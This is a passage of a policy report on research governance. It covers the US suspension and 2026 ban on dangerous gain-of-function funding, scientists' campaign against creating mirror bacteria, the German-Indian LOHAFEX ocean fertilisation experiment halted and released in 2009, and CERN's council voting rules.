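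| 2024 | Not public | Risky part not acceptable as proposed | Funded none of it |

The review group turned down the risky part of two out of four proposals, but it was slow. The first two projects had passed scientific review in 2013 and lost permission for the disputed experiments in 2014, so their teams waited about five years. By then, one project had little more than a year of NIH support left.

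The small number of reviews is harder to interpret. Perhaps few scientists proposed such work, or the prospect of a review deterred them. The number may also be low because the department's experts could review only the projects the funding agency sent them, and the agency first had to decide whether a project met the definition.

A study in Wuhan, China, shows how much depended on that step. The NIH funded it through EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation. Scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined parts of several bat coronaviruses and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Critics say that the 2014 pause should have stopped the study and that HHS should later have reviewed it. Others point out that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change did not make it more transmissible. The NIH concluded that neither the pause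 nor the framework applied. In 2023 the GAO, Congress's audit office, urged HHS to define its terms more consistently and to explain its reviews to the public. HHS had done neither by December 2025, according to the GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

### The suspension of 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic made these definitions a political issue. In December 2024, the Republican majority on a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident. The Democratic minority thought a natural origin was also plausible.

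The Biden administration's broader oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was ready. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) put this into effect on 18 June. Its definition, as quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), covered research on any disease-causing agent or toxin that could make it more harmful or transmissible, whereas the 2014 pause had covered only three kinds of virus.

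According to GAO, the NIH terminated gain-of-function projects in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the others until the new policy was in force. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported that scientists had until the end of June to say whether their grants complied, but its headline mentions only the terminations.

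About 40 projects stopped this way, and roughly half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Scientists complained that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension also covered some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. If these descriptions are accurate, some of the cases look like false stops for the purpose of preventing a pandemic, but the order had a wider aim and tuberculosis is still deadly.

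### The ban of July 2026

The replacement came more than a year later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and the government published it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror-image organisms;
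- weakening people's or animals' immunity to it, or the protection that a vaccine gives;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or re-creating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

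The ban applies only to research that has one of these outcomes and is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses of agricultural trade. Research that merely could lead to a prohibited outcome counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency may fund it after a federal board has reviewed it to make sure it stays outside the ban.

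Scientists applying for funding must first decide which category their project belongs to and confirm the answer in writing. An official at their institution certifies the application. If the project is potentially dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the prohibited outcomes. The federal board then gives the funding agency a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. In a declared emergency, or if the research is critical to national security, officials can ask for a review within 30 days.

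The board is meant to serve all federal agencies. Its members will be officials and specialists without conflicts of interest, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their projects are not dangerous, which addresses a weakness of the 2017 framework. But the funding agency still makes the final decision. The board will also write its own charter and procedures, so the policy does not settle how many members must support a recommendation.

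If a funded project may have unexpectedly crossed into the prohibited category, the scientist in charge must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. A project that has passed its hold point can therefore still stop within a day, if the scientist recognises the problem and reports it.

Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The same penalties can apply if they fail to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. Each award must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue an institution for making false claims.

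The government will not fund any life-science research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere outside the United States by a person or institution of concern. For other foreign projects that could pose a threat, the agency must check that the laboratory meets American safety standards. These restrictions go well beyond gain-of-function research, and even a harmless study in a country of concern loses its funding.

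### Too loose and too strict

The government argues that some experiments carry risks that no likely benefit can justify. In NIH's *Announcement* (2026), the agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. GAO's review of the evidence gives the government's argument some support. GAO found broad agreement that such research can be dangerous, but no broad agreement that it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. But seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental.

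The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines the prohibited research too broadly and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. But he argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would do less to prevent the danger Osterholm raised, that somebody could misuse a published result.

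Lipsitch, now at Stanford, objects instead that agencies could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a vaccine, which on a strict reading changes the species the virus infects. If the policy is read loosely, a scientist could attest that almost any experiment is too well contained to have serious consequences for society. Agencies should also weigh the possible medical benefits against the harm, according to a footnote, so even the outright ban seems to involve some balancing.

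The penalties probably push institutions towards the strict reading. A university may lose its federal funding if it wrongly calls a project safe, but loses only the project if it wrongly calls it dangerous. In a report on 虎嗅网, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told journalists that the policy was intended to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. The audits could correct some overconfident claims of safety, but the policy has no similar check on excessive caution.

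### A deadline in November

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. Counted from 20 July, those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November 2026. Another passage allows agencies 180 days to issue guidance, which would move the second deadline to mid-January 2027.

The NIH does not appear to have published its requirements by early December. *Research Reviews* says that a federally funded research centre will run the board, but further details are still to come "at a later date". The full system therefore seems not to have started in mid-November as planned.

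The delay matters because the projects flagged in 2025 remain paused by default until NIH has its own requirements in place (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The government will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the board exist, and the projects must then go through the new process. Scientists whose work stopped in June 2025 have waited almost a year and a half without a decision on whether their experiments are dangerous. A pause that long can effectively end a project whose grant lasts only a few years.

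### Research that a funder cannot reach

None of these halts applied to all research in the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of the country's research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Universities can also use non-federal money. When a Boston University study caused alarm in 2022, university officials said the federal rules did not apply because the government had not funded the work, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

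The 2026 policy uses federal grants to gain some influence over privately funded work. An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must check all its research in the field and report privately funded work that is dangerous or potentially dangerous, though the policy does not directly forbid that work. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. The policy warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal money, but this has little force for a company that never intends to apply.

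The United States can require a foreign laboratory to follow its safety rules as a condition of a grant. If the United States withdraws the grant, it loses that influence and its right to ask what happens at the laboratory, which may find another sponsor. The Congressional Research Service also warns that restrictions could encourage scientists to move to countries with looser rules or to private institutions in the United States. None of the sources shows how often this has happened.

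Laws can cover research that grant conditions cannot. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone in the United States who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the research. In 2023 it had 226 registered organisations and 8,599 registered people, and violations can lead to fines. In November 2021 HHS added certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the list of regulated agents. But because the programme covers only listed agents, it can miss newly created ones.

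Congress has considered using federal money more aggressively to restrict this research. One Senate bill would cut off all federal research grants to any university or research institute that does dangerous gain-of-function research, even if the government pays for none of that work. The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would instead create a board whose vote decides whether an agency may fund a high-risk project. The board would have a veto that the 2026 policy does not provide, but only over federal funding. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law.

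## Mirror life: giving up a line of research before it succeeds

The US funding ban of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror life, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in every known organism. Scientists might be able to make it in ten to thirty years, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026). In December 2024, 38 researchers, including several who had once hoped to make mirror life themselves, argued in *Science* that nobody should make it.

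### Reversed molecules and missing enemies

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Living things almost always use only one form. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, natural amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are nearly all left-handed, while sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Its parts would still fit together, so it could in principle live and divide like an ordinary bacterium.

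A mirror bacterium would interact very differently with other organisms. Immune systems, viruses and predators often recognise a bacterium by the shape of its molecules, and a reversed molecule may fit them as badly as a left hand fits a right glove. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group behind the *Science* paper, predicts in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that mirror bacteria would completely or almost completely escape immune surveillance. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) gives a slightly milder warning that the body might detect the bacteria but its antibodies would not work. Szostak is certain that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Single-celled predators and many antibiotics might also fail against them.

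Mirror bacteria would also have trouble finding food, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them. But *E. coli* can live on several nutrients that have no handedness, and some bacteria need little more than carbon dioxide and simple minerals. A population grows when its members divide faster than they die, so even a poorly fed mirror bacterium might spread if almost nothing killed it. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which accompanied the *Science* paper, describes risks to people, other animals, plants and the environment. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, quote its warning that such organisms could drive vulnerable species to extinction.

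All this is inference from ordinary biology and from work with mirror molecules. Nobody can test the whole argument without making the organism.

### The people who wanted to build it

Concern that mirror life might be dangerous dates back to at least 1992. A letter in *Science* that year warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and urged anyone planning to synthesise life to consider this before starting (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks* to a workshop).

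It had little effect. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a February 2019 meeting in Virginia where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists suggested daring projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder. Mirror bacteria emerged as a strong candidate. That year the NSF awarded two related grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to the University of California San Diego and Yale, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. The European Union and China also funded mirror-life projects.

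In the same year, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological risks, including this one. Esvelt had helped invent the gene drive, a way to spread a genetic change through a wild population, and had then argued for limits on its use. The more he read about immunity and microbial ecology, the more he worried about mirror organisms. He was not an expert in all these fields, so he asked people who were. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist and immunologist at Stanford. Ornes reports that Esvelt hoped to hear that he had missed something, but Relman did not reassure him.

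The group that eventually formed had members from ten countries. Their expertise ranged from synthetic biology to immunology and evolutionary biology, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). That breadth probably mattered, because people who know how to build a cell may not know what would kill it. The plasmid experts at Asilomar had a similar gap, admitting that they had little experience with epidemic germs.

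In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would not pose extraordinary dangers. They asked funders to refuse support for such work and called for more scrutiny of their findings. Several of them had previously had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, according to a press release from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory where some of them worked.

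This comes close to abandoning the research, though it leaves open the possibility of resuming it. The scientists of 1974 also deferred their experiments until they knew more, but they could learn a good deal by testing weakened bacteria. Safe experiments on mirror life can settle only part of the question. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. Reassuring results would weaken the case against creating mirror bacteria, but they could hardly prove that a forest or an ocean would be safe from them.

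### Much advice and one rule with penalties

The people campaigning against mirror life had identified the danger themselves, so their analysis needed an outside check. In 2025 the Central Committee on Biological Safety, which advises the German government, examined the analysis and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The committee's opinion carries weight partly because much of the campaign's support came from one group of organizations. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a meeting in Geneva, reports that philanthropies and networks concerned with threats to human survival have been prominent in raising the alarm, while mainstream public funders paid for the early science.

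Most of the other activity has been discussion. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted more than 150 experts on 12 and 13 June 2025 for a conference on the science and a possible international framework for regulation. That September the US National Academies ran a two-day workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the 2024 group. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises what individual speakers said and states that these points do not represent a consensus. Three days after the workshop, more than 125 people attended another in Washington that Arizona State University helped to organise. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that they discussed how to govern the field rather than whether to forbid it.

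*Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, went further than these meetings. It calls for a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. But the board is only advisory, so no government has to act on the brief. The 2026 Geneva meeting, held at the World Health Organization, had no decision-making power either, because it was part of a training programme for 38 leaders from government, business and science.

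Funders have made firmer commitments. Several in the United States have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. One of them, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, also gave $30,000 towards the discussions of the risk, according to its grant record, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024). Such a pledge binds only the funder, which can withdraw it, but for a scientist looking for money a refusal has much the same effect as a rule.

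The July 2026 US policy carries penalties, but only for people and institutions that take federal money. It bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms but does not name mirror parts such as enzymes. It also exempts purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern takes part. The policy therefore leaves most of the steps towards a mirror organism to case-by-case judgement.

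No worldwide ban has followed. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told BBC Science Focus in July 2026 that a global moratorium on research explicitly meant to advance mirror cells would be a sensible start. The moratorium would be voluntary and cover only people who admit to that aim, which makes it easier to accept but would also let researchers avoid it by not stating that aim. Others have suggested using the Biological Weapons Convention.

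### How far back to draw the line

The danger comes from mirror bacteria, not mirror molecules. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that mirror-image protein drugs could last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which enzymes break down quickly. They also seem less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins and has helped to write warnings about mirror life, thinks this debate is easier than most because the molecules are useful and fairly safe, while the bacteria are dangerous and not very useful.

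The dispute concerns what lies between them, especially the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. A mirror version could make mirror proteins for medicine more simply than chemists can today, but it would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. At the National Academies workshop, Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, suggested making one might be a red line. Other participants thought large technical hurdles might remain even after someone made one.

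Oehm wants a line well short of creating a mirror organism. If the line is just before the disaster, he argues, even a small violation puts the world at risk. Gérard Escher, an adviser at GESDA, argued in Geneva for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping rules meant to anticipate every danger. A narrow line blocks less of the useful research and is easier to agree on, but it leaves less time to react when someone approaches it.

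A third approach is to pause and reassess the research at several stages. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) call for a more nuanced debate than one about a ban, and want it to cover the technologies that come before mirror life. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the *Science* paper, so a scientist can reject mirror bacteria and still doubt that a ban settles how to handle those earlier technologies. The proposed decision points resemble hold points, except that nobody has the authority to withhold consent. The Carnegie Endowment would start with measures most people already accept, a code of conduct and voluntary promises not to create mirror bacteria, and leave regulation of the earlier technologies until after more discussion.

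Some scientists think even the alarm came too soon. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Ellington doubted that mirror bacteria would compete well with natural ones. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, finds the evidence for immune evasion weak. He points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be a much smaller threat than drug-resistant germs. Romy Chakraborty told the National Academies workshop that it was premature to identify measures to reduce the risk.

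Perrin's objections bear mainly on human patients, who can be saved with antibiotics in hospital. His argument does less to answer the fear that mirror bacteria would spread among wild animals and in soil, where nobody could treat them. Still, the workshop's participants agreed on little about how such organisms would fare in nature, so the sceptics may turn out to be right. If they are, a ban on mirror bacteria alone would lose little, since hardly anyone has a use for them, but a ban on mirror ribosomes might needlessly delay useful medicines. The case for stopping early is therefore strongest for the organism itself and weakens as a ban extends back to its component molecules.

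### Why giving up cost so little

Adam Day of the United Nations University told the Geneva meeting that regulators often take a technology seriously only once markets have adopted it and depend on it. Mirror bacteria had no market, since no company sold them and no patients were waiting for them. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* describes interest in making them as academic and notes that chemical synthesis can meet the medical demand for mirror molecules. Researchers who gave up the organism could keep working on the parts they found useful.

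Little money had also been invested. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost of creating mirror microbes at about half a billion dollars. The two NSF grants of 2019 came to less than one per cent of that. Because so few laboratories aimed to create them, a paper with 38 authors could include some of the people whose agreement mattered most. A later campaign might have had to persuade investors, employees and a government that had promised results.

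Rivalry gave nobody much reason to continue either. A government may keep a dangerous project going because it fears that a competitor will finish first, but finishing first would not protect it from a bacterium that infects people and crops everywhere, whichever country's laboratory let it escape. This reasoning is less persuasive to someone who wants to cause harm, and Esvelt worried that mirror organisms could become weapons.

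Research that is far from succeeding is easy to abandon, but its dangers are also easy to ignore. The 1992 letter changed nothing for a generation, and funders were still backing the idea 27 years later. Investigating the danger was nobody's job, and nobody looked at it closely until a philanthropic grant paid for the work. Members of a research consortium who wanted to settle their stopping conditions while they had little to lose would have to fund that investigation themselves, when the project still looked harmless.

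No one has yet had to give up a mirror bacterium they were close to making. The scientists who signed the warning believe that no one is now trying to make one, but they have no inspectors to confirm this, and the incentives could change as the work becomes cheaper. John Glass of the Venter Institute, another signatory, imagines in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* a future drug company that promises to build mirror life safely and asks the public to trust its containment. He has called for laws against creating such organisms, which would bind a company even if it needed no grant and had signed no pledge.

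## LOHAFEX: a two-country ocean experiment suspended at sea in 2009

Giving up mirror bacteria was easy partly because nobody was close to making them. LOHAFEX was much further along when the German research ministry suspended it in January 2009, with 48 scientists and 20 tonnes of iron sulphate already on a ship in the South Atlantic. The ministry let the experiment go ahead thirteen days later.

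LOHAFEX (*loha* is Hindi for iron) was a joint experiment by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and India's National Institute of Oceanography. A lack of iron limits the growth of algae in much of the Southern Ocean. The scientists wanted to add iron to a patch of water, let the algae bloom and find out where the carbon the algae absorbed ended up. If dead algae sink deep enough, their carbon stays out of the atmosphere for a long time. This process may help explain the climate of past ice ages, and it had also led a few companies to plan ocean fertilisation businesses.

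Planning began in 2005. The two institutes' parent organisations signed an agreement in New Delhi on 30 October 2007, with both heads of government present, according to IPY's *LOHAFEX* (2009), a press release from the German institute. The partners split the costs about equally. *The Expedition of the Research Vessel "Polarstern" to the Antarctic in 2009* (Smetacek and Naqvi, 2010) records that the German icebreaker *Polarstern* left Cape Town on 7 January 2009 and reached Punta Arenas, Chile, on 17 March. Twenty-nine of the scientists came from India and ten from Germany.

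They fertilised 300 square kilometres, an area about the size of Munich, with two tonnes of dissolved iron and added another two tonnes 18 days later. The Alfred Wegener Institute's *Lohafex provides new insights on plankton ecology* (2009) gives a total of six tonnes, but the total was probably four, because each dose used ten tonnes of a hydrated iron salt that is about one-fifth iron.

### "Coastal waters" and "utmost caution"

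Two recent international texts dealt with such experiments. In May 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a UN treaty, met in Bonn at a conference chaired by Germany. By consensus, they asked governments not to allow ocean fertilisation until it had an adequate scientific basis and a global control mechanism existed. The one exception, as quoted by the campaigning organisation ETC Group (2024), was for "small scale scientific research studies within coastal waters".

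That October the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol, two linked treaties on dumping at sea, adopted a resolution of their own. They ruled out commercial fertilisation and told governments to assess research projects with "utmost caution", but they did not restrict research to small areas or to the coast.

Neither text clearly bound Germany. The London resolution was non-binding, as the IMO's *Draft report of the 1st Meeting of the Intersessional Technical Working Group* (2009) confirms. The CBD itself is binding law, but the German government told parliament that opinions differed on whether the Bonn decision was binding too (Deutscher Bundestag, *Das LOHAFEX-Experiment im südlichen Polarmeer*, 2009). *Ozeandüngung und kein Ende?* (Lutter, 2009), a critique by a marine ecologist at the conservation group WWF, calls both texts "soft law". The CBD also has no direct penalties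 for countries that ignore its decisions.

The sharpest dispute was over the term "coastal waters", which nobody had defined. The experiment would take place on the high seas, but the Alfred Wegener Institute argued that the water there had earlier touched the coasts of South America and South Georgia and still contained coastal plankton. ETC Group replied that by this reasoning much of the world's ocean could count as coastal.

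Wajih Naqvi, the Indian co-chief scientist, thought the phrase was a mistake. In a letter from the ship (*LOHAFEX*, Naqvi 2009), he pointed out that coastal ecosystems are more sensitive than the open ocean, and argued that the London resolution had superseded the Bonn decision. The German government rejected the second argument. Lutter explains that the negotiators chose coastal waters because governments can supervise experiments there more closely than on the high seas. That is a sensible reason even if Naqvi was right about the ecology.

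People also disagreed about whether 300 square kilometres was small. The government said it was the smallest area in which scientists could still measure an effect after weeks of mixing with the surrounding water.

### Thirteen days in January

The German environment ministry learned of LOHAFEX on 19 November 2008, from an enquiry by the Foreign Office. Public protest began only around the time the ship sailed. Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean fertilization experiment draws fire* reports that Mariam Mayet of the African Centre for Biosafety unsuccessfully asked South Africa to have the iron unloaded or keep the ship in port. On 8 January, the day after departure, ETC Group published *German Geo-engineers Show Iron Will to Defy Global UN Moratorium* (2009). Naqvi found the timing suspicious because *Science* had mentioned the experiment more than a year earlier.

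Sigmar Gabriel, the environment minister, had chaired the Bonn conference. He wrote to the research minister, Annette Schavan, that the experiment "destroys Germany's credibility", and his ministry asked hers to halt it immediately. Her ministry replied that it had thought the institute already had the environment ministry's agreement (TerraDaily). The ministers belonged to different parties in a coalition that faced an election that September.

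Gabriel could only ask for the experiment to be stopped, and ETC Group complained in its *LOHAFEX Update* (2009) of 13 January that the scientists seemed to be ignoring him. When Schavan's ministry suspended the experiment, the institute complied. Waghorn (2009) reported that the institute said the ship would keep heading for the study area, but the team would start only if an independent evaluation produced no objections.

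The table combines the ship's log with the dates the government gave the Bundestag. A newspaper report cited in parliament dates the suspension one day earlier.

| Date | In Germany | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | The research ministry suspends the experiment | *Polarstern* continues towards the study area |
| 16 January | The institute submits a risk assessment, and the research ministry tells the London Convention's secretariat about the review | Scientists take test measurements in a promising eddy |
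| 19 January | Reviewers are at work | Scientists inspect icebergs as a possible alternative |
| 22 January | The Foreign Office writes a memo on the disputed legal questions | The search for a suitable eddy continues |
| 23 January | The environment ministry receives the outside reviews | The search continues |
| 25 January | The Federal Agency for Nature Conservation sends the environment ministry its opinion | The ship returns to the first eddy |
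| 26 January | Three ministries meet, and the research ministry releases the experiment | The news arrives during measurements |
| 27 January | | The crew begins spreading iron |

Four institutions wrote reviews. The British Antarctic Survey and the marine institute IFM-GEOMAR in Kiel considered the ecology, while a Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg and the Walther Schücking Institute in Kiel considered the law. IFREMER, a French marine institute, declined to write one because it had little capacity and no experience with large iron experiments.

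It is not entirely clear who chose the reviewers. Schiermeier (2009), in *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended*, reported that the ministry had asked the Alfred Wegener Institute to commission the assessment of its own experiment. The government said in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Polarstern-Expedition und Algendüngung* (2009) that the research ministry arranged the reviews in agreement with the Foreign Office and the environment ministry.

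The reviewers expected no lasting harm to the ecosystem and found no breach of international law. Schavan said that after studying their reports she was convinced there were no scientific or legal objections (Yahoo News, 2009). The same day, the Federal Environment Ministry (2009) publicly objected that the site was not in coastal waters, that nobody had guaranteed independent monitoring, and that the nature conservation agency had found gaps in the risk assessment.

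The condition for releasing the iron was less strict than it sounded. Only objections from the selected reviewers counted, and the research ministry decided whether they had raised any. If both ministries had needed to consent, the iron would not have been released.

The two ministries disagreed less about direct harm than their statements suggest. The nature conservation agency thought the bloom might cause harm within the eddy but did not expect permanent changes. Lutter also thought one controlled experiment posed no danger to the ocean, but worried about imitators. The environment ministry feared the experiment would encourage a market in ocean fertilisation. It cited an interview in which the project's leader had predicted that objections to adding iron would be "swept aside" once people felt helpless about climate change.

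Karin Lochte, director of the Alfred Wegener Institute, denied that LOHAFEX was a test of climate engineering. But in the same statement, *Polarstern expedition "LOHAFEX" can be conducted*, she said that studies like it would help governments decide whether fertilisation could protect the climate. Reviewers could estimate the iron's effect on plankton, but they could not predict from that whether a company would later use the experiment as a precedent.

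### What India could decide

Naqvi wrote that India's planning commission had already approved the experiment after a thorough evaluation, and that each country had to carry out its own review because no international body existed to do so.

This approval was not enough to restart the work. A German institute operated the ship, which sailed under the German flag, and the German research ministry decided to suspend the experiment and later to let it proceed. India was paying half the costs and had supplied most of the scientists, but had no vote on either decision. It could presumably have ended the experiment by withdrawing its people and money, but it would have needed another ship to continue without Germany.

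India did have influence. Its science ministry, its embassy in Berlin and the research institutes involved all pressed Germany to keep its commitments. This gave Germany reasons to release the experiment that were unrelated to its safety. The German government later acknowledged that cancelling LOHAFEX would have harmed cooperation with India and could have damaged Germany's reputation as a reliable research partner.

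### A cheap halt that came late

The government said the suspension delayed fertilisation by only "a few days". The ship would have spent most of the thirteen days travelling and looking for a site anyway. Before the halt, the institute had expected the journey from Cape Town and the site search to take about two weeks, which would have allowed a start around 21 January. The remaining six days of delay may not all be due to the ministry, because the eddies the scientists had originally wanted to use proved unstable. The Indian partner was understanding about the delay. The plankton then developed faster than expected, so the experiment lost no useful time.

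In return, the government and the public learned more about the risks. The institute had shown earlier analyses to its scientific advisers, but it did not submit an assessment based on the London treaties' guidance until 16 January, nine days after the ship sailed. The halt also came before the only irreversible step. It worked much like the hold points that nuclear regulators set in advance, except that the ministry created this one during the voyage.

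The same review could have taken place before the ship sailed. The environment ministry had known about the experiment for seven weeks before departure, and the outside reviews took about ten days. Instead, Germany and India confirmed the project by contract in December. By the time anyone asked for an independent opinion, a refusal would have wasted much of an expensive voyage. The scientists had considered studying the water around melting icebergs as a "Plan B", but found it unsuitable. This does not show that the reviewers gave in to pressure, but they would have been easier to trust if a refusal had been less expensive.

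The review also wasn't updated as the experiment changed. The final site was about 1,000 kilometres east of the planned one, and Gabriel argued that parts of the reviews no longer applied (Lutter). Smetacek and Naqvi considered the new site still influenced by coastal plankton, though at the eastern edge of the productive region.

The government also seems not to have known how much iron had been added. On 26 February it told the Deutscher Bundestag that the scientists had used ten tonnes of iron sulphate, half the planned amount, although they had added the second dose about twelve days earlier. Nothing suggests that this dose did any harm, but the mistake supports the environment ministry's complaint about monitoring.

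### A bloom that stored little carbon

The algae grew, but little of the extra carbon sank. Martin, Rutgers van der Loeff and colleagues (2013) found in *Iron fertilization enhanced net community production but not downward particle flux* that chlorophyll and the algae's production of organic matter roughly doubled. To estimate how much carbon was sinking, they measured thorium, a natural radioactive element that clings to sinking particles, and got similar results inside and outside the fertilised patch. Floating traps at depths of about 200 and 450 metres also caught no more carbon after fertilisation, though some may have drifted away from the patch.

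In earlier experiments, much of the bloom had been diatoms, algae with glassy shells that can sink to great depths. Diatoms need silicic acid to build their shells, and this water had very little. Other algae grew instead, and small crustaceans called copepods ate many of them. The second dose of iron had no noticeable effect. Smetacek and Naqvi report no toxic algae and no harmful change in the gases they measured.

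The Alfred Wegener Institute concluded that adding iron would not remove much carbon dioxide across the northern half of the Southern Ocean, where silicic acid is scarce. LOHAFEX's results weakened the case for commercial fertilisation, which opponents had feared the experiment would encourage. If Gabriel had succeeded in stopping it permanently, opponents would not have had this evidence. While the ship was still at sea, the government had similarly said that small experiments could provide scientific grounds for outlawing the practice.

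In February 2009 the government knew of no plans for further fertilisation experiments with German participation. The dispute, the disappointing results, or both may have discouraged them.

International rules changed more clearly, though the London parties had already begun work on them in October 2008. At a working group in February, German officials explained how their government had handled LOHAFEX. The group's draft would have required outside scientists to review each proposal and limited approvals to a defined area and period. IMO's report also records a proposal that experimenters report to the regulator on whether they had met its conditions. The parties adopted a final assessment framework in 2010 (UN Atlas of the Oceans' *IMO* (2010)).

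On 18 October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol went further and adopted an amendment to regulate ocean fertilisation, according to Climate Diplomacy's *Marine geoengineering including ocean fertilization to be regulated under amendments*. The amendment allows permits only for legitimate scientific research (PortNews, 2013). National authorities would still decide, so two German ministries could have the same disagreement again, but they would have to resolve it before the ship released any iron.

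## CERN: judging its own collider safe, closing an experiment and ending cooperation with Russia

Germany and India had no joint council that could vote on LOHAFEX, so one partner's ministry decided alone. CERN, often the model for proposed public AI laboratories, has had such a council since 1954. CERN runs particle accelerators, which drive beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together so that physicists can study the debris.

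### One country, one vote

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), last amended in 1971, lets each member state send up to two delegates to the Council but gives it one vote. Countries with higher national incomes pay more but get no extra votes. The table shows the main voting rules and what they meant in 2008, when CERN had 20 members and was preparing to start its largest machine.

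| Decision | Votes needed | With 20 members, all voting |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific, technical and administrative policy, unless another rule applies | More than half of the members voting | 11 |
| Annual budget | Two-thirds of the members voting | 14 |
| Approving a new programme or changing its definition | Two-thirds of all members, and two-thirds of those taking part in the programme | 14 |
| Appointing or dismissing the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | 14 |
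| Expelling a member that fails to meet its obligations | Two-thirds of all members | 14 |
| Admitting a new member or amending the Convention | All members | 20 |

The Council has to meet only once a year, and the Director-General runs the laboratory between meetings. He or she attends Council meetings but cannot vote, and may not take instructions from any government.

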